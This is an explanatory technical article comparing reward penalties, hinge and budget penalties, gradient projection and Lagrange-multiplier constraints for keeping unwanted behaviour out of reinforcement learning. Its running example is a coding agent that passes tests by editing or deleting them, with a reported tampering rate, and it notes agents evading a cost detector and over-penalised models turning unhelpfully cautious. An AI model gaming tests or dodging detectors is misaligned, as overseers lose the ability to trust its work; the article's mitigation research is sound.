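# Inequality constraints versus penalties for keeping unwanted behaviours out of reinforcement learning

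## Constrained decision problems and three ways to enforce a limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high reward. Training therefore strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, wanted or not. Developers who can measure an unwanted behaviour can restrain it during training in three main ways. They can subtract a penalty for it from the reward, require training to keep it within a set limit, or remove the part of each update that would increase or decrease it. Much of the theory was developed for physical machines. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), for example, motivates it with an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or harm people nearby. Developers now apply the same mathematics to language models.

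A coding agent in training receives a software repository with a known bug, changes the code, and earns a reward if a set of tests then passes. Passing the tests only approximates a correct fix (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026), and agents are known to sometimes earn the reward by modifying or deleting the tests instead of fixing the bug. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed attempts by one of its own models and found test tampering in 3.69% of them. Those attempts passed 47% of the time, against 60% for all attempts, so tampering was not a reliable way to pass in that environment, which the team had already hardened against known leaks. This comparison is weak, however, because an agent may tamper mainly on problems it cannot otherwise solve. Attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time.

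Suppose the developer allows the agent to edit the tests in at most 1% of episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. The limit is above zero because a detector will flag some innocent edits, and some repairs require changing a test.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the policy is the model's next-token probabilities, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Running the policy from start to finish produces an episode τ. Its return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards in the episode, often with later rewards discounted. The expected return J_R(π) is the average of R(τ) over all the episodes the policy might produce, weighted by their probability.

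Training moves the model's parameters θ in the direction that raises J_R fastest. That direction is the policy gradient:

∇J_R(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here E is an average over episodes, and the sum runs over the actions a_t that the agent took in situations s_t. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts its derivation from the probability of a whole episode, which is a product of policy terms and environment terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. In this basic form, every action in an episode gets credit in proportion to the same return. If the agent reads the bug report, edits the failing test and passes, the update raises the probability of every action it took, including the edit.

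The cost is a number, separate from the reward, that measures the unwanted behaviour. For the coding agent it is 1 if the agent edits the tests during the episode and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost J_C(π) is the fraction of episodes with an edit. Replacing R(τ) with the episode's cost in the formula gives the cost gradient, the direction that raises test editing fastest. In this basic form, only episodes with an edit contribute to the gradient estimate, so if 1% of episodes have an edit, about five in a batch of 500 contribute.

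A Markov decision process is the standard model of such an agent: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more costs, each with a threshold d. With one cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit d, which is 0.01 for the coding agent, is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that at least one feasible policy exists.

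The threshold's meaning depends on how the developer defines the cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on video game characters, recommends costs of 0 or 1 because the threshold then becomes a rate that a designer can state in advance, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time. If the cost instead counts edits, an agent that makes five edits in 0.3% of its episodes averages 0.015 edits per episode and breaks a threshold of 0.01, although 99.7% of its episodes contain no edits.

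An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy among its best, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows why with a two-state example. An agent in the left state can stay and score 0, or move right, which scores +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. An agent in the right state stays there and scores +1 on both. Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four and only the first step counts. Always moving right breaks the limit, and always staying left earns an average of 0.25. Moving right a third of the time earns 0.5 and meets the limit exactly. Similarly, if editing tests raises the coding agent's reward, the best policy under the 1% limit may edit them in the full 1% of episodes, because a CMDP doesn't penalise edits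 within the limit.

### Inequality, equality and slack

The condition J_C(π) ≤ d is an inequality constraint. An equality constraint, J_C(π) = d, would require the agent to edit the tests in exactly one episode in a hundred. The type of constraint also affects which moves are available during the search for a solution. The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* illustrates this with the task of minimising x₁ + x₂, using a circle of radius √2 as the constraint. Under the equality, the point has to stay on the circle, so small moves can only run along it. The inequality also allows points inside the circle, from which any short enough step is permissible. From a point on the edge, steps inward or along the edge are allowed, but outward steps are not. Both problems have the same solution, (−1, −1).

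The slack is the distance to the limit, d − J_C(π). With a limit of 1%, an agent that edits the tests in 0.4% of episodes has 0.6 percentage points of slack, and its constraint is inactive. At exactly 1%, the slack is zero and the constraint is active. A policy with the Qwen model's rate of 3.69% would be infeasible.

### Three changes to one update

Let g be the reward gradient and b the cost gradient. Ordinary training takes a small step along g. To a first approximation, a step along any vector v changes the cost in proportion to the dot product b·v, so the step makes test editing more common if b·v is positive and less common if it is negative.

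A fixed penalty replaces g with g − wb, where w is a weight that the developer fixes before training. This is the gradient of J_R − wJ_C, so it is equivalent to training the agent on the reward minus w times the cost. The threshold d does not appear in this gradient. The Qwen Team's monitor applied a penalty to the tokens of flagged attempts.

A one-sided constraint acts only when the limit is at stake. In linear form it asks that b·v, scaled by the step size, be no larger than the slack. While there is plenty of slack, g passes unchanged. When the constraint is active the slack is zero, and the condition becomes b·v ≤ 0. A gradient that already lowers the cost still passes. A gradient that would raise it gives way to the nearest vector that does not:

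v = g − (g·b / b·b) b

The formula subtracts just enough of b to bring the dot product to zero. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, use it to protect a network's performance on old tasks while it learns new ones. They say the earlier method they build on treats the losses on old tasks as inequality constraints, "avoiding their increase but allowing their decrease". Their rule tests every gradient as though the constraint were active, whereas a rule with an explicit threshold can leave the gradient unchanged until the slack runs out. If the policy is already over the limit, the slack is negative and the linear condition requires a step that lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues solve a version of this linear problem at every update. A common alternative is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the policy breaks the limit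 and falls while there is slack.

Two-sided projection applies the same formula at every step, whatever the sign of g·b and whatever the slack. The textbook chapter uses this method for equality constraints, but here it holds J_C at its present value, regardless of d. An agent that starts at 3.69% therefore stays near 3.69%, at least to first order. The idea was already used in continual learning, where Orthogonal Gradient Descent, as *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) summarises it, makes each new gradient orthogonal to those of earlier tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to language models, projecting gradients onto a trusted subspace.

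A model with two parameters illustrates the differences. Let the first parameter control how readily the agent edits tests and the second how well it repairs code, so b = (1, 0). Let the constraint also be active. The table gives the update under each rule for two reward gradients, with the first-order changes in cost (b·v) and reward (g·v) per unit of step size.

| Rule | Update, g = (2, 1) | Cost | Reward | Update, g = (−2, 1) | Cost | Reward |
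|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | (2, 1) | +2 | +5 | (−2, 1) | −2 | +5 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | (1, 1) | +1 | +3 | (−3, 1) | −3 | +7 |
| Penalty, weight 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | (−5, 1) | −5 | +11 |
| One-sided constraint | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | (−2, 1) | −2 | +5 |
| Two-sided projection | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

With g = (2, 1), the reward pulls the agent towards test editing. Both projections remove that pull and keep the improvement in repair. A penalty of weight 1 only halves the pull, so the policy still exceeds its limit. A weight of 3 lowers the cost but overshoots, and the reward falls because the update loses more reward through the first parameter than it gains through the second.

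When g = (−2, 1), increasing the reward already reduces editing, so the one-sided rule leaves the gradient unchanged. The two-sided rule still deletes the first component, which loses the reduction in cost and four fifths of the gain in reward. The penalties push further towards less editing. Their reward gains are large because their steps are longer, and at equal step length the unmodified gradient gains slightly more reward.

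If the agent edited tests in only 0.2% of episodes, leaving slack below the limit, the one-sided rule would leave a small step along g = (2, 1) unchanged, while both penalties and the two-sided projection would alter it exactly as before. All of these figures are first-order approximations, so a finite step on a curved surface can raise the cost even when b·v is zero. Achiam and colleagues criticize an earlier gradient-projection method, by Uchibe and Doya, for failing to prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.

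### What the limit applies to

"At most 1% of episodes" limits an average over episodes. A developer may mean something stricter by "constraint". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For the coding agent, the important differences are between three kinds of limit. An average limit requires J_C(π) ≤ d. A per-episode limit requires the total cost of every episode to stay within the threshold with probability 1. A per-action limit requires the cost of every action to stay within the threshold with probability 1.

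An agent can meet a limit on average while going far over it in individual episodes. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, consider an agent with two actions. Going left brings reward and one unit of damage, after which the agent chooses again; going right ends the episode. If the limit is four units in every episode, the best policy goes left four times and then right. The agent must remember how much damage it has done, so Castellano and colleagues give it a running budget of the damage still allowed. Without memory, the only policy that always stays within the limit goes right immediately and collects the least reward. If the limit applies only to the average, an agent can go left with probability 0.8 at every step. It then averages four units of damage per episode but exceeds four in about a third of its episodes.

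A chance constraint falls between the two, since it caps the probability that an episode contains any violation. The coding agent's limit is already a chance constraint, because the average of a 0-or-1 cost is a probability. This is no longer true if the cost counts edits. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. A cap on the expected count therefore implies the same cap on the probability, but the reverse does not hold, as the agent with five edits in 0.3% of its episodes illustrates. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats cumulative and probabilistic constraints as related but not equivalent.

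Language-model training mostly limits the average cost across responses rather than the cost of each one. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a model to be helpful within a limit on harm, starts with a limit on every response but replaces it with a limit on the expected cost, because guaranteeing safety for every possible response is hard. Under the definition in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), a response is safe only if its cost is zero or less. Three responses with costs of −1, −1 and +2 average zero, which satisfies the expected limit even though one of them is unsafe. A cost of either 0 or 1 prevents this offsetting, but an average can still hide violations concentrated in one type of task. For example, an agent that edits the tests in 5% of its Java tasks and nowhere else meets a 1% limit if Java makes up a fifth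 of its work.

Per-action limits often work best when enforced outside training. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot joint's torque limit, where exceeding the limit even once can ruin the hardware, and note that engineers often enforce such limits with an external safety filter. The coding equivalent is to make the test files read-only. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a survey of reward hacking, observes that such hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty on drift. However, they cover only the exploits that somebody foresaw. For example, the Qwen Team had removed later commits from its repositories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it, but its model still found solutions to copy.

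### Where the approaches part

*IR³* (2026) offers both a penalty and a constraint as remedies for reward hacking, but the two-parameter example does not settle the disagreements a developer faces in choosing between them. A penalty of weight 2 would have turned (2, 1) into (0, 1), exactly as the projections did. That does not show whether a single weight, chosen in advance, can do as well over a whole training run, in which g and b change at every step. The developer also needs to know whether the theorems for constrained methods cover only the final policy or every policy during training, what they assume about the gradients, and how far a policy exceeds its limit while it is still learning.

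The last difficulty with b is that a developer rarely observes the true rate of test editing and has to rely on a cost model, which may be a classifier, a set of patterns or another trained detector. Any of the three approaches may behave differently once the policy can lower the measured cost by making edits that the detector misses.

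## The case for reward penalties

A penalty turns a constrained problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent still maximises a single number, so the developer can keep the existing training code and change only the reward. For the coding agent, that can mean subtracting a fixed amount w from the reward for every episode in which it edits the tests.

Constrained training usually adds a Lagrange multiplier, which a primal-dual method updates together with the policy. The multiplier starts to rise only after the policy has broken its limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how this lag leads to unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is small, excessive caution once it has grown, and oscillation between the two. The multiplier also needs its own learning rate. In *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, Jain, Vaswani and colleagues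 (2022) varied the settings of a primal-dual method on a small grid world and found large differences in performance, even though the method had exact knowledge of the environment. A second method, which had no multiplier, was also sensitive to its settings, so removing the multiplier doesn't by itself make training robust.

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, makes a similar trade. It replaces a network of multipliers, which tended to oscillate, with one fixed weight, but concedes that the multipliers give stricter safety guarantees. For language models, *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that multiplier updates are unstable and take too much computation. The computation argument is weaker, since a single average limit adds only one number to update, and Safe RLHF trained a language model that way.

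Penalties also suit behaviours that are a matter of degree. Suppose a developer wants shorter answers. No particular length makes an answer unacceptable, but every extra token costs money and takes time to read, so a penalty per token is easy to justify. The developer sets the size of the penalty and training determines the length, whereas with a constraint the developer would set a length limit and training would determine the penalty. Standard training from human feedback already penalises drift by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps this penalty even though it sets a threshold for harm.

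Choosing a penalty weight is harder for test editing. With a weight of 5, one episode with an edit cancels out five passes, and few developers could explain why the weight should be 5 rather than 3 or 8. They could more easily defend a limit of 1%.

### Three kinds of penalty

Researchers use the word "penalty" for three methods that behave differently.

| Penalty | Amount subtracted | When it applies |
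|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | w times the cost | In every episode with a cost |
| Penalty on the excess | ρ · max(0, J_C − d) | Only while the policy's average cost is over the limit |
| Budget penalty | A penalty n | Only in episodes that overspend a cost budget |

The fixed penalty from the previous section is the weighted sum r − wc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and w is a fixed weight. It contains no threshold, so the developer has to search for a weight that produces an acceptable rate of test editing. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that each weight defines a different decision problem and that little theory connects the weight to the resulting safety. In some problems, no weight yields the constrained solution.

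Unlike a weighted sum, a penalty on the excess takes the limit into account. Researchers often call it a hinge penalty, because its graph is flat up to the limit and slopes beyond it. With a limit of 1% and ρ = 10, an agent that edits tests in 0.4% of episodes gets no penalty, and an agent that does so in 3.69% gets a penalty of 0.269. A weighted sum with w = 10 would give them penalties of 0.04 and 0.369. With the hinge penalty, the gradient is g below the limit and g − ρb above it, so training switches between the unmodified update and a fixed-penalty update.

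However, the hinge has to act on the average cost. If a developer applies it to each episode separately, an episode with an edit is penalised by ρ · (1 − 0.01) and every other episode gets no penalty. That is a weighted sum with w = 0.99ρ, and the 1% threshold has almost no effect. Pandit and colleagues point out that the average of the individual excesses is never smaller than the excess of the average, so penalising each response separately is more conservative.

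A budget penalty applies to each episode separately. For example, an agent might be allowed three test edits per episode and receive a penalty of n if it makes a fourth.

### When a finite weight is enough

The two-state problem from the previous section shows how a hinge can recover the constrained solution. Moving right a third of the time earned a reward of 0.5 and met the limit exactly. Moving right more often raises the reward and the violation by the same amount x, which can be as large as 0.5. Under a hinge of weight ρ, the agent's score is therefore

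0.5 + x − ρx.

At ρ = 2 the score is 0.5 − x, so the best choice is x = 0, the constrained solution. At ρ = 0.5 the score is 0.5 + 0.5x, so the agent does best by always moving right.

The crossover is at ρ = 1, which is the optimal multiplier λ* for this problem. In general, λ* is the extra reward the best policy could get for each unit the limit is raised. Because policies can randomise, raising the limit brings diminishing gains, so a policy that exceeds the limit by x can get at most λ*x more reward than the best feasible policy. The hinge penalty subtracts ρx from that policy's reward. If ρ is greater than λ*, the penalty for any violation outweighs the extra reward, and researchers call the penalty exact because the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one.

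Both Zhang and colleagues and *SafeRL-Kit* state this theorem for weights at or above the largest multiplier, but the weight must be strictly larger. In the two-state problem, when the weight equals the largest multiplier (ρ = 1), the score is 0.5 for every x, so policies that break the limit tie with the one that meets it.

In the two-parameter example, where g = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0), a hinge penalty of weight 3 gives an update of (2, 1) just below the limit and (−1, 1) just above it. Training moves back and forth across the limit, and if two thirds of its steps start above, the average update is (0, 1), the same as under the one-sided constraint. A weight of 1 gives (1, 1) above the limit, so the policy keeps moving further above it.

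A quadratic penalty, ρ times the square of the excess, does not have this property. In the two-state problem, the score for an excess of x becomes 0.5 + x − ρx², which is highest at x = 1/(2ρ). A weight of 2 leaves a violation of 0.25 and a weight of 50 leaves 0.01, but no finite weight removes it. The penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small enough violation always adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

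The quadratic penalty is still useful because it has no kink at the limit, which makes convergence easier to prove. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use it to train agents that explore widely within a limit. They prove that the final policy comes within a chosen tolerance of achieving the best objective value and satisfying the limit. They assume only that some feasible policy exists, whereas many analyses of primal-dual methods also assume a policy that satisfies the limit with room to spare.

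#### How large the weight has to be

A developer who wants an exact penalty doesn't know λ*, but can bound it. Let π₀ be the policy with the lowest possible cost and let ζ = d − J_C(π₀) be its slack, the largest that any policy can attain. Jain and colleagues prove that the constrained problem satisfies strong duality: with the multiplier set to λ*, the best weighted score equals the return of the best feasible policy π*. Since π₀ can't beat the best weighted score,

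J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π₀) − λ*(J_C(π₀) − d) = J_R(π₀) + λ*ζ.

Rearranging gives λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π₀))/ζ. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The difference between two returns can't exceed it either, so

λ* ≤ 1/(ζ(1 − γ)).

For example, if γ = 0.99, the limit on discounted cost is 10, and the safest policy has a cost of 5, then ζ = 5 and λ* is at most 100/5 = 20. A hinge penalty with any weight above 20 is therefore exact.

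The coding agent earns at most 1 per episode, and an agent that never edits tests has a slack of 0.01, so the same reasoning gives λ* ≤ 100. The intermediate inequality can give a much tighter bound. Suppose unrestricted training would reach a pass rate of 65% and the best agent that never edits tests would reach 60%. The best feasible agent can't pass more than 65% of the time, so λ* is at most (0.65 − 0.60)/0.01 = 5.

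Jain and colleagues note that a developer can find ζ by solving an unconstrained problem that ignores the main reward and considers only the constraint. They use the bound to cap the multiplier in their own primal-dual method, but it works equally well for choosing a penalty weight. The bound is unusable when the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, as with a limit of zero edits, because ζ is then zero and the bound is infinite. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes a related difficulty with limits that apply in every state. The true multiplier may tend to infinity in critically dangerous states, and a finite hinge then gives only an approximate solution, which the paper's method corrects in a second stage.

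Pandit and colleagues offer a guarantee that does not depend on λ*. They state that if rewards never exceed R_max in size, a hinge weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the optimal policy's violation below ε. Their proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a return of at least zero. If returns can be as low as −R_max, the weight must be doubled for the proof to hold. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of one percentage point, the required weight is 100. In their experiments, they instead use a moderate weight chosen by trial.

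#### Hinges in practice

Zhang and colleagues added hinge penalties to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. Their objective is the standard PPO objective with one hinge term added for each cost. Training can start from a policy that is already over the limit, which log-barrier penalties do not allow because they become infinite there. Their exactness theorem covers the small problem solved at each update, so the penalty weight it requires can change during training. To handle this, they rescale the reward and cost estimates to a common range, and they report that one fixed weight then works well across their robot-control tasks.

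For language models, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Pandit and colleagues that varied the training objective and the cost model separately. With the cost model from Safe RLHF, human evaluators judged 64.0% of responses safe after training with a multiplier and 70.3% after training with a hinge. With Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, the figures were 75.3% and 93.6%. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful also rose, from 59.2% to 63.0% with the Safe RLHF cost model and from 65.6% to 90.3% with the new one. The hinge's safety advantage was about three times as large with the new cost model, so the result reflects the combination as much as the penalty. They trained only one policy for each combination, so it is unclear how much of the smaller difference was due to chance.

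### Penalties for overspending a budget

A budget penalty sets a stricter target than a limit on the average. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds to the agent's state a running budget like the one Castellano and colleagues used. The agent receives its normal reward until the budget falls below zero. After that, it receives a penalty n at each step instead.

If n is very large, the agent should almost never overspend. To see why, let A be the highest return possible without a budget and B the highest return of any policy that always stays within it. For simplicity, let an overspent episode pay n once. The second policy never pays, so it scores B. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as much, although its return is at most A and it pays n with some probability p. Therefore A − np ≥ B, which gives

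p ≤ (A − B)/n.

As n grows without limit, p goes to zero. If the pass rates A and B are 65% and 60%, the probability of overspending is at most 1% with n = 5 and at most 0.1% with n = 50.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove a version of this bound in which the penalty is proportional to the episode's total cost. They also derive a finite penalty weight that is always enough to keep the average cost within a limit. This weight ensures only that the policy is feasible, so the policy may be more cautious than the limit requires and earn less reward.

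The limit argument fails if no policy can always stay within its budget. Suppose random disturbances push a robot over budget in at least 0.5% of episodes whatever it does. Every policy then incurs an average penalty of at least 0.005n, and every score falls towards minus infinity as n grows, so the limiting problem no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Sootla and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the limiting problem has an optimal policy with finite cost. This assumption can be demanding, because Gaussian noise, which they mention as an example that meets their other mathematical conditions, is unbounded and may carry an agent into danger under any policy. Training still works in such an environment with a large finite n, but the agent may give up most of its reward to cut its violation rate from 0.6% to 0.5%.

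In a pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues tested policies from five training runs on 100 episodes each. With the budget penalty, every episode stayed within budget, while agents trained with multipliers or with Constrained Policy Optimization sometimes exceeded it. Five hundred episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. In a more complex navigation task, a few episodes with the penalty went over budget.

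In some tasks, tracking the budget matters as much as the penalty. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state in a double-pendulum task, the agent became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and performed far worse. The same change made little difference in the simpler pendulum task, where all test episodes started from nearly the same position.

The method is also easy to add to existing systems because it changes the environment, not the learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to five algorithms. Because the budget is part of the state, a developer can train one policy on many budgets and choose a budget afterwards. However, the method does not address violations during training.

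*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compares a limit on average cost with a stricter target in a driving task. The agent with the average limit kept its mean cost just under budget but sometimes incurred more than twice the budget in a single episode. When the limit applied only to each episode's excess over the budget, the excess almost disappeared and the agent lost relatively little reward. Both agents used a multiplier, so the improvement came from measuring the excess in each episode, not from fixing the weight.

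Zimmer and colleagues adapted the budget penalty to language models. They train a small model to solve problems while keeping its reasoning plausible under a larger teacher model. Each token gets a higher score the less likely it is under the teacher, and the running average of these scores must stay below a limit. Under a weighted sum, predictable text elsewhere in the response could offset a serious logical error. Under their penalty, the response receives −n from the moment the average crosses the limit, and later text cannot undo this. They do not need to add the remaining budget to the state, because a language model already conditions on everything it has written.

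### The cost of a large weight

These theorems support using large weights, but they describe the optimal policy, not how easily training finds it. A large, rare penalty makes the gradient noisy. If 1% of episodes incur a penalty of 100, the penalty averages 1 per episode with a standard deviation of about 10. A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so most of the variation in the training signal comes from the few episodes with violations.

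A large penalty can weaken the task signal in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several attempts at the same prompt and scores each by its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half of 16 attempts pass, a pass and a failure are 2 standard deviations apart. If one of the failed attempts also receives a penalty of 100, the gap between a pass and an ordinary failure shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations. The model then learns to avoid the violation but learns very little about fixing the bug.

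Zimmer and colleagues reduce this noise by computing part of the gradient exactly. They use the teacher to work out which possible next tokens would cross the limit, whereas an ordinary update uses only the token that the model sampled. This removes the noise from the choice of the next token, but not from its later consequences.

Approximation error also grows with the weight. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of each update from situations the old policy encountered, which differ from those the new policy will encounter. They show that the worst-case error is proportional to the penalty weight and to the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. If a developer doubles the weight, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its previous value to keep the same bound, so training must take smaller steps.

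In experiments, Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but that values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs lay between 0 and 1, and note that the differences were small.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, report a much larger effect. Their method, A-GRPO, adapts GRPO to controlling the engine and battery of a hybrid vehicle. Each episode has 3,605 steps and must end with the battery between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. The penalty grows with the distance outside this band. They tried penalty weights from 100 to 1,000 and measured the share of episodes that met the requirement during the last fifth of training.

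| Penalty weight | Episodes meeting the requirement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39.8% |
| 350 | 79.7% |
| 1,000 | 49.2% |

They conclude that the smallest weight gave too weak a signal and that the largest destabilised training by making the gradient too noisy. The sweep used a single random seed. At the chosen weight of 350, four seeds gave results from 66.9% to 84.0%, a spread of about 17 points. The 30-point fall between 350 and 1,000 is larger than that, so it is probably real. But the sweep can't locate the best weight precisely, because a weight of 300 gave 75.0%, well within the spread. The weight was also a cap on an adaptive multiplier rather than a fixed value, though the multiplier stayed close to the cap in the main runs. The pattern may carry over to language models, but the numbers depend on the scale of this task's rewards.

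Training can also succeed but produce an overly cautious policy. Pandit and colleagues compared two settings of their hinge penalty on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, their cost model rated every response safe, but many responses became much less helpful, including ones that were already harmless. In theory, an exact hinge would not cause this, because its penalty is zero below the limit. In practice, the average cost fluctuates from batch to batch, and a strong correction after each apparent violation can push the policy well below the limit.

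Jiang and colleagues reduce timidity by lowering the penalty weight during training. They multiply it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the limit, until it reaches a set minimum. This recovers some reward, but it makes the weight depend on the policy's recent behaviour, which brings back part of the second dynamic that a fixed penalty was meant to avoid.

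## The case for one-sided constraints

Anyone with a large enough sample of a trained agent's episodes can check whether it meets a 1% limit on test editing. A penalty weight sets only how edits trade off against passes, and it does not imply any particular rate of editing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, base their case for constraints on this difference, arguing that when a requirement is non-negotiable, developers should train against the threshold itself instead of a weighted sum with fixed weights. They do not object to hinge penalties, which already contain the threshold.

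A threshold has the same units as the quantity it limits, so a developer can carry it over between models or tasks. The effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the reward and on how much the unwanted behaviour helps to earn it, so a weight that worked for one model may fail for the next. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example, built from sine and cosine curves, in which no fixed weight reaches the constrained solution.

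They also argue that limits make teams more accountable. Raising a limit from 1% to 2% openly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 5 to 4 looks like routine tuning, even though the agent may then edit tests more often. This argument is more about how teams work than about optimisation. A team that trains with a penalty could also publish a 1% limit and refuse to release any model that exceeds it. But it would have to retrain with a new weight after each failure, so whether this is practical depends largely on how many runs it takes to find a good weight.

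### How a multiplier enforces a limit

The usual way to train against a threshold is to combine the reward and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The goal of training is to find the policy whose minimum value of L over λ is highest. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If a policy is feasible, the minimum is J_R, reached at λ = 0. Training therefore aims for the feasible policy with the highest J_R.

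In practice, training alternates between two steps. It measures the cost on a batch of episodes and updates the multiplier,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is the multiplier's step size. Then it updates the policy along g − λb, exactly as if the developer had set a penalty weight of λ. With a limit of 1% and η = 20, the first few updates for the coding agent might look like this:

| Update | Measured edit rate | η(J_C − d) | λ afterwards |
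|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.69% | +0.538 | 0.538 |
| 2 | 3.0% | +0.400 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 1.5% | +0.100 | 1.038 |
| 4 | 0.4% | −0.120 | 0.918 |

If the rate then stays at 0.4%, λ falls by 0.12 per update and reaches zero after eight more. The agent then trains on the reward alone until the rate exceeds 1% again.

The constraint is one-sided because the update clips λ at zero. Without clipping, λ would become negative if the rate of test editing stayed below the 1% limit for long. Subtracting a negative multiple of the cost would then reward the agent for editing tests, and training would push the rate up towards 1%. Ramirez and colleagues use this unclipped rule for equality constraints.

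The multiplier λ stops changing only when the cost is exactly at the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the limit. In the two-parameter example, where g = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0), the policy update is (2 − λ, 1), so test editing stops rising when λ reaches 2. This is the weight that matches the projection, and the developer does not need to know it beforehand. *IR³* proposes the same kind of rule for keeping reward hacking in language models under a ceiling, and compares the multiplier to a thermostat.

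The final value of λ is also informative. If training finds the best feasible policy, λ settles at the optimal multiplier λ* from the previous section, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the rate at which tightening the limit reduces the best achievable reward. With a fixed penalty, the developer has to choose this rate before training. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing often means no policy can meet the limit.

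If η = 0, the multiplier stays at its starting value, and the method is a fixed penalty with that value as its weight. Some work described as constrained reinforcement learning works this way. For example, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) keeps its multiplier fixed and leaves updating it to future work, although it derives a bound on true performance from a cap on the cost.

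### Tuning a step size instead of a weight

The multiplier method replaces the penalty weight with another setting, the step size η, and Jain and colleagues found that a primal-dual method could be sensitive to its settings. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a poor step size makes training worse at solving the intended problem, while a poor penalty weight changes the problem.

They tested this with a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes. The average predicted probability of class 0 had to be at least 70%, so the classifier had to give up some accuracy. They trained it with each of 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier.

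No penalty weight came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average probability between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. The multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. With the five smallest, one of which was zero, λ grew too slowly. The classifier was 84% accurate when the multiplier reached the target, but only 74% accurate with the closest penalty weight, which overshot the target by five points.

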